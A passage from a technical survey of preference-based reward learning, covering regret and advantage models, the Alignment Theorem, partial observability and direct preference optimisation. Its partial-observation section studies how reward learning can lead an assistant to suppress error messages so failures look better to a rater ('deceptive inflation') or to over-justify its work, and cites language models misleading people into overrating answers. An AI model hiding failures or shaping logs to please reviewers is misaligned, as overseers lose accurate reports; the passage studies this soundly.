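The maximum-entropy advantage differs slightly from the regret in the original model. Suppose α = 1 and a state has two equally good actions. The policy takes each half the time, so both have an advantage of log 0.5, or −0.69. In a state with only one available action, that action has an advantage of 0. A rater who compares maximum-entropy advantages therefore prefers the only available action to either of the two good ones 67% of the time, whereas a rater who compares ordinary regret is indifferent because none of these actions is a mistake. The difference shrinks as α falls. The ambiguity about the reward is the same as before, since Skalse and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy policy also determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

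Hejna and colleagues also show that the fitted policy is optimal for some reward function, however little data the learner has. This is a weak guarantee, because any policy π that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the reward α log π. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions the rater never saw. To discourage such policies, the researchers multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ below 1 during training. Raising the probabilities of both segments then improves the fit slightly, so the learner favours actions that occur in the data.

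Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The segments were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A well-trained agent's estimates of regret determined which segment was preferred. The main comparison was with a method that learns a reward function and then trains a policy on it. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks if the robot received exact positions, and the two methods were about equal on most tasks if it received images. Contrastive preference learning used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for the other method.

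The learner must know the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues say would be hard to communicate in practice. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses an extended version of the method that compares the policy with a reference policy, with A*(s,a) = α log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. An action then has a positive advantage if the optimal policy takes it more often than the reference policy does.

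### Does it matter which policy produced the segment?

The optimal advantage scores a move as if the agent will act optimally from then on. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that this isn't regret in the usual sense, which compares the best possible return with what the agent's own policy achieves. If π is the policy that produced the segment, they score each move by

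Q^π(s,a) − V*(s),

where Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking a and then following π.

The two scores can rank the same moves in opposite order. In the sloping corridor, suppose one agent climbs to the near cell but always steps back, so it never leaves. Another agent stands still once and then walks out. Ignoring the bonus for unpredictability, the optimal advantages are 0 for the climb and −0.61 for standing still, so the climb is better. Under Cho and colleagues' score, the climb gets −16.6 because it starts an endless loop, while standing still still gets −0.61. A rater who judges this way almost always prefers standing still. A learner that interprets the answer as a comparison of optimal advantages will infer that climbing is a mistake.

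Cho and colleagues call this problem likelihood mismatch. When a dataset mixes segments from good and bad policies without labels, the learner can see contradictory preferences about the same move and attribute them to chance in the environment. Their remedy is to record which policy produced each segment. They prove that, in the maximum-entropy setting,

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α × D,

where D is the expected discounted sum of the differences between π and π* in the states that follow, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score of a move is therefore α log π*(a|s) − αD. It still depends only on policies, so the learner can fit π* directly as before.

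Comparisons based on regret can't distinguish between reward functions that have the same maximum-entropy optimal policy, because Cho and colleagues show that all such functions give the same scores. If rewards depend only on the state and action, two reward functions have the same maximum-entropy optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

They compared the methods on the same six robot-arm tasks. One dataset came from policies that succeeded about 50% of the time, and the other also included data from policies that succeeded about 20% of the time. The table shows the average success rates over the six tasks when each segment appeared in only one comparison.

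| Method | Similar policies | Mixed policies |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference learning | 51% | 40% |
| Learning a reward, then a policy | 69% | 58% |
| Policy-labelled preference learning | 72% | 66% |

Adding the policy labels helped most on a bin-picking task with mixed policies, where it raised the success rate from 18% to 84%. On a door-opening task with the same kind of data, learning a reward first had a success rate of 44%, compared with 34% for using the labels.

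These results also reverse the earlier ranking of contrastive preference learning and reward learning, with reward learning doing better in 23 of 24 cases across all the datasets and tasks. Cho and colleagues produced their simulated preferences somewhat differently and warn that they may be noisier than those Hejna and colleagues used. The size of any advantage from learning a policy directly may therefore depend heavily on the quality of the answers.

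When policy labels are missing, Cho and colleagues assume each segment came from a policy that would always take the actions shown. This assumption lowered performance only slightly when the data came from similar policies, but substantially when they came from mixed ones. Accurate labels therefore seem to matter most for varied data, although the method already outperformed contrastive preference learning by 21 points on the less varied dataset.

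All the preferences in these experiments came from a trained agent's estimate of regret, so the experiments don't show that people take the agent's policy into account. To do that, a rater who sees a two-second clip would have to guess what the agent would do next. If the rater judges only the decisions in the clip, the optimal advantage is the right score and Knox and colleagues' theorem applies without any labels. If the rater also penalises the agent for mistakes it seems likely to make later, the learner has to know or estimate the policy behind each clip.

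## What if the rater has mistaken beliefs or sees only part of what happened?

The regret model assumes that the rater knows how to do the task. Raters often don't, and some agents are meant for tasks that people find hard. Under fairly general conditions, a learner can correct for a rater's wrong beliefs about what will follow a segment. Wrong beliefs about what happened during the segment are harder to correct for, because the rater's answers may lack the necessary information even when the learner knows exactly what the rater believes.

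### A door that isn't there

Suppose the undiscounted corridor has six cells, numbered by their distance from the exit, and each move earns −1. The rater wrongly believes there is a second door in the far wall, one move beyond cell 6. From cell 4, the real exit is four moves away and the imaginary one is three, so the rater thinks the agent should walk away from the real exit.

If this rater judges by regret, the answers imply that the best action in cells 4 and 5 is to walk towards the far wall, and that the best action in cell 6 is to push against it. Suppose the learner is given the true layout, which has no door, and assumes that the rater knows this layout too. It can then fit the answers only with a high reward for pushing against the wall. An agent that starts in one of those cells and optimises the learned reward will push against the wall forever. Marklund and Van Roy give a similar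 example with a treasure on a grid, where the rater believes that an agent leaving on the left comes back on the right. They object that regret mixes up what the rater wants with what the rater believes.

Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped-return model, which scores a segment by its undiscounted return plus the rater's own estimate V of the last state's value. V can be any function of the state, so it can be wrong. Knox and colleagues had earlier tried this score with the optimal values V* instead of V.

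Suppose the rater compares two segments that start in cell 4. One moves two steps towards the wall to cell 6, and the other moves two steps to cell 2, so both have a return of −2. The rater who believes in the second door expects a further return of −1 from cell 6 and −2 from cell 2. Adding these to the segment returns gives scores of −3 and −4, so with β = 1 the rater picks the segment ending in cell 6 73% of the time. A rater who knows the corridor expects −6 and −2 instead, which gives scores of −8 and −4, and picks that segment 2% of the time.

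The two raters give very different answers but have the same reward function. A learner that fits both R and V to enough answers finds a reward of −1 per move for each rater and attributes the disagreement to V. It can then discard V and plan with its own knowledge of the corridor.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) defines a related score that also accounts for where the segment began. This score, the change in expected return, is the return within the segment plus V*(last state) minus V*(first state). It equals the previous section's first formula for regret, the one that includes luck, with the sign reversed.

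If two segments start in the same state, V*(first state) cancels, so the change in expected return ranks them the same way as the bootstrapped return with V = V*. But the model assumes that the rater knows the transition probabilities and the optimal values, so it doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy base their model on two axioms. They consider lotteries over infinite trajectories, since an agent's policy ultimately produces such a lottery.

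- **Reward representation.** Some reward function R expresses the rater's preferences between such lotteries. The rater weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the difference in expected discounted return is zero or positive in the limit as γ approaches 1.
- **Alignment.** The rater has a forecast, consisting of a policy and transition probabilities, of how any segment will continue. The rater prefers segment A to segment B exactly when they prefer the endless future that begins with A and follows the forecast to the one that begins with B. Under the forecast, the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on where the agent starts.

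The rater's forecast need not be correct. The Alignment Theorem states that, under these axioms, there are functions R and V whose bootstrapped return ranks segments exactly as the rater does, and that in any such pair, R expresses the rater's preferences between endless futures.

1. Let m be the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. The long run doesn't depend on the starting state, so m is the same after every segment.
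2. The total future reward may be infinite, but the expected total of R − m is finite. Let V(s) be that total from state s.
3. The rater's preference between two futures then depends only on the sum of R − m within each segment plus V of its last state. This is a bootstrapped return with the reward function R − m.
4. If another pair ranks all segments the same way, its reward function differs from R − m only by a positive scale factor and a constant. V cancels when two segments end in the same state, and long segments can then take the place of lotteries.

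The rater's beliefs therefore affect V, which the learner discards, and m, which changes every reward by the same amount. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a goal square and 0 elsewhere. A rater who expects the robot to reach the goal and stay there has m = 1, so R − m is 0 in the goal and −1 elsewhere. A rater who expects it to step back and forth between the goal and a neighbouring square has m = 0.5, so R − m is 0.5 in the goal and −0.5 elsewhere. In both cases the goal is worth 1 more per step than any other square.

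The constant is harmless here because every trajectory never ends. To apply the theorem to a task with an exit, we have to treat "outside" as a state in which the agent stays forever, with its own reward. If the learner shifts all the other rewards but resets the reward for "outside" to zero, the agent may again prefer to stay in the corridor.

### When the past has lasting effects

The condition on the long run is the theorem's most restrictive assumption. In the corridor, a rater who expects the agent to leave eventually satisfies this condition, because every future then ends outside. But if the rater expects an agent that is still inside at the end of a segment to stay there forever, the average reward is −1 per step after a segment that ends inside and 0 after one that ends outside, so no single m exists.

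This rater prefers any segment that ends outside to any segment that ends inside, however long the walk. No finite V can reproduce that preference. If V were 1,000 higher outside than inside, the bootstrapped return would be higher for a single step inside the corridor than for a walk of 1,002 steps that reached the exit. If V outside were raised further, the same mismatch would occur with longer walks.

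The condition applies to the rater's forecast, not to the environment. If a machine breaks permanently, a rater who knows the damage is permanent may not satisfy the condition, but one who wrongly believes that a broken machine can always be repaired may. The theorem is therefore least applicable to irreversible mistakes, which are often the ones a designer most wants the agent to avoid.

The alignment axiom also excludes a rater who judges by return alone. Suppose a step from state 1 earns 1, a step from state 2 earns −1, and V is zero in both states. The rater prefers a segment that moves from state 1 to state 2, with return 1, to an empty segment in state 1, with return 0. But any future that follows the empty segment starts in state 1, so it also earns 1 on its first step and at worst then moves to state 2. No forecast can make the empty segment less desirable than the other segment,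 so the preference violates the axiom.

Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding a fictitious state with zero reward, which the agent enters as soon as the segment ends and never leaves. The axioms then hold, and the theorem covers the return model too.

The model also keeps the rater's beliefs fixed. A rater who watches an agent push against the far wall for several steps would probably stop believing in the second door. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to a rater who is uncertain about the environment and learns from the segments.

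### Two raters with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the model on a 5×5 grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step in that corner earned 1, and each step in any other square earned 0. Both raters believed that at each step the robot had a 90% chance of moving closer to the goal and would otherwise stay put. The second rater also believed that the robot could walk through an outer wall and reappear on the opposite side, so it gave every corner a high value.

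The raters compared three-state random walks by bootstrapped return with Boltzmann noise. The researchers left out pairs that ended in the same square to make the task harder. For each rater, the learner fitted 50 numbers, a reward and a value for each square. It recovered the shared reward function from either rater's answers, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

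This is a lot of data for such a small grid. A person working at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need 12 to 21 hours to give that many answers. Separating goals from beliefs thus seems possible in principle, but it takes many comparisons, at least with short random segments.

Much of the slowdown comes from the values. When the researchers multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 or 8, learning became much slower. Suppose the last squares of two segments differ in value by 7. An extra reward of 1 in the better segment raises the rate at which the rater chooses it from 99.91% to 99.97%, which is very hard to detect. If the segments end in the same square, the values cancel, and the same reward raises the rate from 50% to 73%.

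Comparing segments with a common end state sped up learning in the experiment, especially when the values were large. The designer can choose such pairs without knowing anything about the rater's beliefs, but can't use this method to compare the direct results of different end states, such as success and failure.

### When the rater can't see everything

The raters in Marklund and Van Roy's model may be wrong about the future, but they see every state and action in the segment. A person who checks an assistant's work often sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who have to guess what happened from partial evidence like this.

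In their model, the states produce observations, and the rater forms a belief about the full sequence of states from the observations alone. The belief B(s|o) is the probability that the rater assigns to the state sequence s after seeing the observations o. The score of o is the expected return under this belief,

Σ B(s|o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true return and the sum is over all state sequences. The rater compares these scores with Boltzmann noise. The belief can be any probability distribution, so it doesn't have to be accurate.

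Ordinary reward learning treats the rater's answers as comparisons of the true returns, even though the rater judged only what they observed. When each state always produces the same observation, inverting the choice rates recovers the rater's score for what they saw of each behaviour, up to a constant. An agent trained on these scores is therefore rewarded for how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

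### Hidden errors and needless proof

Lang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a software assistant. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The rater reads only the log. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt to install CUDA reduces the reward by 5. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with error messages suppressed. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so these reduce the reward by a further r, where r = 1 in this example.

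If an attempt to install CUDA fails with errors suppressed, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. The log looks the same if the assistant installs the drivers and never tries to install CUDA. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see this log. The table gives each policy's expected return and how good the policy looks to the rater on average.

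| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return, CUDA works 50% of the time | How it looks, suspicion 50% | True return, CUDA works 10% of the time | How it looks, suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. But hiding the errors looks better to the rater, who thinks a hidden failure may have been a sensible decision to stop and gives it some of the credit for one. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if the rater overestimates it by more on average and it looks better to the rater. The average overestimate is 1.5 for hiding errors and zero for logging them. The definition refers only to the rater's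 mistakes, so it does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because a hidden failure looks better than a logged one only if the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), or 83% when r = 1. In the paper's simulations, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

When CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the suspicious rater penalises the log that stopping produces. Trying CUDA with errors logged looks better to the rater because it shows that the assistant isn't hiding a failure, although it lowers the true return by 3.5 on average. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which occurs when a policy makes the rater underestimate the agent less on average but has a lower true return. They compare it to a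 doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

In this second case, no level of suspicion on the rater's part leads to the right policy. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, whereas trying CUDA with errors hidden produces it only if the attempt fails, and otherwise the log shows a success. So as long as CUDA has some chance of working, hiding errors always looks better than stopping.

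Lang and colleagues prove that every such failure involves deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Suppose that each state always produces the same observation, that one policy is truly best but doesn't look best, and that another looks best but isn't truly best. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a lower true return than the truly best policy, so it must have either a larger overestimate, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or a smaller underestimate, which makes it a case of overjustification.

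The problem arises because the rater doesn't know which policy produced the log. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy and the environment could estimate the policy's expected return correctly without reading the log. Real raters are far from this ideal. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes credited it with grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

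### What the answers reveal when the belief is known

Suppose the learner knows the rater's belief for every possible log. It can then look for a return function that explains the answers given that belief, instead of treating the log as the whole truth. Lang and colleagues prove that G₂ fits the answers as well as the true return function G exactly when

G₂ = G + G' + c.

Here c is a constant, and G' must be the return function of some reward function and have an average of zero under the rater's belief for every log. Such functions form a linear subspace, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. With full observation, the subspace contains only zero, which agrees with Skalse and colleagues' result for Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories.

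If all trajectories start in the same state, c already includes the effect of potential shaping. A nonzero G' is more serious because it changes some returns relative to others and can change the best policy.

The CUDA example has such a G'. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, because there are no errors to show. Suppose the rater who sees this log thinks both settings are equally likely. The answers then determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 11. Values of −9 for success with errors logged and 31 for success with errors suppressed have the same average.

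With these values, if CUDA works half the time, the expected return is −6.5 for logging errors and 13 for hiding them. Even a learner given the rater's exact belief can therefore train the assistant to hide errors. More answers wouldn't help, because the rater never sees anything that distinguishes the two kinds of success.

In Lang and colleagues' other example, the ambiguity disappears. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one, so a log that mentions only Python can mean that the assistant stopped there or installed NumPy successfully. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. The assistant can also ask for a detailed log that shows success, but this annoys the rater and subtracts r = 1.

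The learner can work out the value of Python alone from logs that have only one explanation:

(return for Python and failed NumPy) − (return for failed NumPy alone) + (return for doing nothing).

The penalty for the failed attempt cancels, leaving the return for Python alone. The learner can use this to interpret the ambiguous log. If the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy was installed silently, the log scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 more than Python alone. A learner that knows the rater's 90% estimate can then infer that NumPy is worth 5.

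The two cases differ because the rewards for Python and failure appear in several logs, while those for success with errors logged and success with errors suppressed appear only in the same log. Partial observation therefore causes lasting ambiguity only when no combination of observations separates two outcomes that matter.

Ordinary learning also fails in the NumPy example. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to try installing it with the default log. With a trusting rater at 90%, an assistant trained the ordinary way stops after installing Python and still gets credit for NumPy. With a suspicious rater at 10%, it produces the detailed log that the rater doesn't want.

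Lang and colleagues trained learners on both NumPy cases and on the two CUDA cases from the table. Ordinary learning found the best policy in none of the four cases, while learning with the correct belief found it in three. It failed in the CUDA case with a 50% chance of success, where the assistant still hid errors. The answers didn't determine the best policy in the other CUDA case either, and the researchers attributed the good result there to luck.

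### When the learner's model of the belief is slightly wrong

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors are tolerable if there is no ambiguity. Suppose the learner's table of beliefs differs from the true one by at most ρ, and the learner chooses the return function whose expected values are closest to the rater's scores. For small enough ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most

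ρ × (size of G) × Q,

where Q depends on how well the rater's beliefs distinguish between return functions. This also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the inferred returns.

The factor Q can be large, as the NumPy example shows. If the true probability is 90% and the learner assumes 80%, it infers that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.8 = 5.6 instead of 5, but still chooses the right policy. If the true probability is 10% and the learner assumes 20%, it infers a value of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The default log then has an expected gain of 0.75, compared with 1.5 for the detailed log, so the learner chooses the wrong policy. The assumed probability is off by 10 percentage points in both cases, but the error matters more when the rater gives little weight to the possibility whose value the learner needs to infer.

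### Beliefs about features

A table of beliefs about every possible sequence of states would be far too large to specify for most tasks, and people don't form such detailed beliefs. Lang and Forré assume that the rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether the robot is holding the ball. Each trajectory has a true strength for every feature, and each observation leads the rater to a belief about those strengths. The return is the sum of the true strengths, each weighted by how much the rater values that feature. The rater's score for an observation is the same weighted sum, with the believed strengths in place of the true ones.

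For example, suppose there are two features, "holding the ball" and "close to the ball". From the front, a hand hovering near the ball looks as if it is holding it, so the rater believes that both features are present and gives a score of 1. The rater may value holding the ball at 1 and being close to it at 0, or the other way round. Scores for front views of hands on or near the ball can't distinguish these possibilities, because the rater always believes that both features are present.

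The learner needs only one side view of a hovering hand to infer that holding the ball must be worth 1, because the rater sees that the hand is only close to the ball and gives a score of 0. The learner knows that the hovering hand in the front view wasn't holding the ball either, so it can correct the rater's earlier score of 1 and assign that behaviour a return of 0.

Lang and Forré prove that the comparisons fully determine the return function when every trajectory's true feature strengths are a weighted sum of the feature strengths the rater would infer from some observations. They call such a belief model complete. The rater can still be wrong about individual observations, as long as the learner knows how the rater is wrong. Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity. For example, if the designer knew that people don't value closeness for its own sake, the front view would be enough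 to determine the return function.

For simplicity, their main results assume that the rater reports scores directly, so the learner knows the scores' zero point as well as the differences between them. The learner must also know the features, their true strengths and the rater's beliefs about them, which is a strong assumption for a task that people struggle to judge.

Lang and Forré relax this with the idea of covering. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of return function and rater's scores that the other allows. A complete model that covers the rater's true one can replace it, even if it uses different features. A model covers the true one if a linear map translates its features into the rater's in a way that fits the rater's beliefs about each observation. As a preliminary proposal for future experiments, Lang and Forré suggest building such a model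 from the internal representations of a large AI model, because these may contain the features people care about.

### When the learner has to guess what happened

So far we have assumed that the learner knows what the agent did and only the rater has to guess. In practice, the learner may also have to infer hidden states, such as what a user intends or believes, using an imperfect model of the environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses how errors in that model affect the learned reward.

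The learner records the actions and observations in each trajectory and uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the hidden state at every step. It then fits a reward function to the comparisons, using these probabilities in place of the states. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores based on the probabilities that a perfect model would give, so all the errors in belief are the learner's.

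Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward that has three parts:

- **Sampling error** comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons.
- **Model error** comes from the learner's wrong probabilities for the hidden states.
- **Regularisation error** comes from a term that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons provide little information about some features.

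More comparisons directly reduce only the sampling error. With the regularisation that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, the other two parts grow roughly with the square root of the average error in the learner's probabilities, so halving them requires cutting that average error to about a quarter. Once the sampling error is small, improving the model of the environment helps more than asking the rater more questions.

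The bound holds only if errors in the learner's probabilities don't build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci guarantee this with the condition

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the next-state distributions overlap when the agent takes the same action in different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the distributions of observations from different states overlap. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If κ_P is 0.5, for example, κ_Φ must be above 2/3.

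The condition requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. It fails in the corridor, where κ_P is 0 because each move has only one possible outcome and the agent's next cell depends on its current one. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may still do well in such environments without this guarantee.

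## What do comparisons identify when the agent is a language model?

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons in which a rater chooses between two replies to one prompt. We can treat the prompt x as a state and the whole reply y as a single action with reward r(x,y). Liu and colleagues note that many methods also treat prompts as independent, so a reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

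### One free number for each prompt

With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the log-odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ equal r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). The rater never compares replies to different prompts, so we can add any number f(x) to the rewards of all replies to prompt x without changing the choice probabilities. A dataset with 16,000 prompts therefore leaves 16,000 of these numbers undetermined, one for each prompt.

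For example, suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and another asks about a medical symptom. For each prompt, the rater picks the good reply over the poor one 73% of the time. Rewards of 1 for the good reply and 0 for the poor one fit the rater's choices on both prompts. But rewards of −9 and −10 fit the choices on the medical prompt equally well, and in that case even the good medical reply has a lower reward than the poor reply about France.

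A neural network trained on these answers still gives every reply a definite score, and its scores for different prompts may look comparable. Liu and colleagues show where such scores come from when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Learning the reward is then a logistic regression on the differences between two replies' features. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, is the same for both replies and cancels, so the answers provide no information about its weight. The regression does estimate weights for features of the reply, and scores are partly comparable across prompts because these weights are assumed to be the same for every prompt.

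### The best policy under a penalty

After fitting a reward, developers train the model to earn more of it. The learned reward is unreliable for replies unlike those in the data, so they also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise

E[r(x,y)] − τ E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where both expectations are over replies drawn from π. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number τ is the weight of the penalty. Papers often call it β, but here β is the constant in the rater's noise.

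Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy in four steps.

1. Combine the two terms into −τ E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ)))].
2. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) over all replies. Dividing each term of the sum by Z(x) gives probabilities that add up to one. Call this policy π*.
3. The objective now equals τ log Z(x) minus τ times the KL divergence of π from π*.
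4. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*.

The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x).

The number f(x) that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt does not affect the best policy. Adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/τ), which cancels. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and τ = 1. The best policy gives the first reply 73% and the second 27%, and these probabilities are the same if the rewards are −9 and −10.

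### Direct preference optimisation

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = τ log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two replies to that prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and adjust the language model π until the formula fits the rater's answers. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

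Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't restrict the rewards that DPO can represent, as long as reward functions that differ only by some f(x) are treated as equivalent. Subtracting τ log Z(x) from any reward function gives an equivalent one of the form DPO uses. DPO therefore picks the member of each equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1. In the example, log Z is 0.62, so the rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62. Rewards of −9 and −10 become the same two numbers.

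The theorem concerns exact optima, so the two methods can still differ in practice. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-4 compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. It preferred the DPO model's summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

### Why scale does not cancel

The odds between two replies under the best policy are

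(odds under the reference model) × exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/τ).

With τ = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better reply over the worse one by e, or about 2.7. A gap of 2 multiplies them by e², or about 7.4. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability, the better one's share of their combined probability rises to 73% in the first case and 88% in the second. If the reference model makes the worse reply ten times as likely, the better one's share rises to 21% or 42%.

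Positive scaling can therefore change the optimal policy here, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. A designer who doesn't know the rater's β, and so doesn't know the unit of reward, can compensate by trying several values of τ. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one task.

A single τ can't correct a unit that varies between prompts. Suppose raters judge arithmetic with β = 2 and poems with β = 1, and the true gap between a good and a poor reply is 1 for both. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a gap of 2 for arithmetic and 1 for poems, so the model moves further from the reference on arithmetic than on poems. The response times and annotator agreement that Kaufmann and colleagues used might help detect these differences in β.

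In the extreme case of noiseless answers, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and the best policy never gives the losing reply, whatever the value of τ. The penalty then restrains the model only because training stops early or the network can't fit the answers perfectly.

### When the free number matters

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of replies to one prompt, such as generating sixteen replies and showing the user the best one. The comparisons provide no basis for uses that compare scores across prompts, such as blocking every reply that scores below zero or looking for the prompts on which a model does worst.

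DPO's choice of Z(x) = 1 does not give scores for different prompts a common zero point. No reply has a probability above 1, so with τ = 1 a reply's score can't exceed −log π_ref(y|x). If the reference model already gives a correct answer 95% of the time, that answer can score at most about 0.05. A mediocre reply to another prompt scores about 1.1 if training has made it three times as likely.

A falling score also doesn't mean that a reply has become worse. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average score of replies drawn from the reference model must fall below zero as training moves the model away from the reference model. In the example, the average is −0.12. Developers had noticed that DPO often makes even the preferred replies less likely. The result predicts this if the reference model was trained on those replies, as is common.

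The free numbers can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a large term that varies between prompts makes the updates noisier, although it doesn't change the optimum. Some methods therefore subtract the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, s. This has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight by s, so the model responds to small differences on an easy prompt as strongly as to large differences on a hard one.

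A designer needs information from outside the comparisons to give scores a common zero point. One proposal is to fix the reward of the reply "I don't know" at zero on all prompts, so correct answers score above zero and wrong ones below. This makes a threshold meaningful, provided declining to answer is equally good or bad for every prompt.

### Conversations and the discount factor

In a conversation, a reply affects which prompt comes next, so its value includes the number that comparisons leave free for the next prompt. Suppose a user asks a vague question. The model can answer at once, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation, or ask what the user means, which earns 0 and leads to a second prompt. A good reply to the second prompt earns 3 and a poor one earns 2. Without discounting, asking and then replying well earns a total of 3, so asking is better than answering at once.

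If a rater compares replies to each prompt by their immediate reward, the rater's choices are equally consistent with rewards of −1 and −2 for the replies to the second prompt. Asking would then earn a total of −1, so the model should answer at once. Developers avoid the problem by treating every reply as the last, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. The model then answers at once under either set of rewards, which is a mistake under the true rewards.

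Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, object that nobody has justified setting γ to zero for systems built for long conversations. Under their alternative reading of the same training method, raters judge replies by regret, and the learned score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the value of what follows. In the example, asking has an advantage of 0 and answering at once has an advantage of −2, so a rater who judges by regret picks asking 88% of the time. A rater who judges by immediate reward picks it 27% of the time. If the learned score is an optimal advantage, a model that always gives the highest-scoring reply acts optimally over the whole conversation, and the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor.

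The program and its output are the same under both readings, but the difference matters when someone adds up scores over several turns. The best reply to each prompt has an advantage of zero, but the learned scores still include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A learner that adds up these scores without first shifting them so that each prompt's best score is zero can go wrong in the same way as before.

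The argument also assumes that the model picks the highest-scoring reply. If the model is penalised for diverging from the reference model, the score has to be the advantage under the penalised objective, which accounts for the penalties the model will incur later.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Comparisons of finished, one-turn replies can't show whether raters judge by return or by regret. Both replies start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the two models predict the same choices. Knox and colleagues name three things that the models treat differently: the value of the starting state, the value of the final state, and luck. Each could be tested in an experiment with conversations.

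- **Final state:** Show raters the same pair of replies, but tell some of them that the user will leave afterwards and others that the conversation will continue. If raters judge by return, this makes no difference. If they judge by regret, a clarifying question should do better when the conversation continues.
- **Starting state:** Ask raters to compare replies to different prompts, such as a perfect answer to a trivial question and a decent answer to a hard one. A regret rater compares each reply with the best possible reply to its own prompt.
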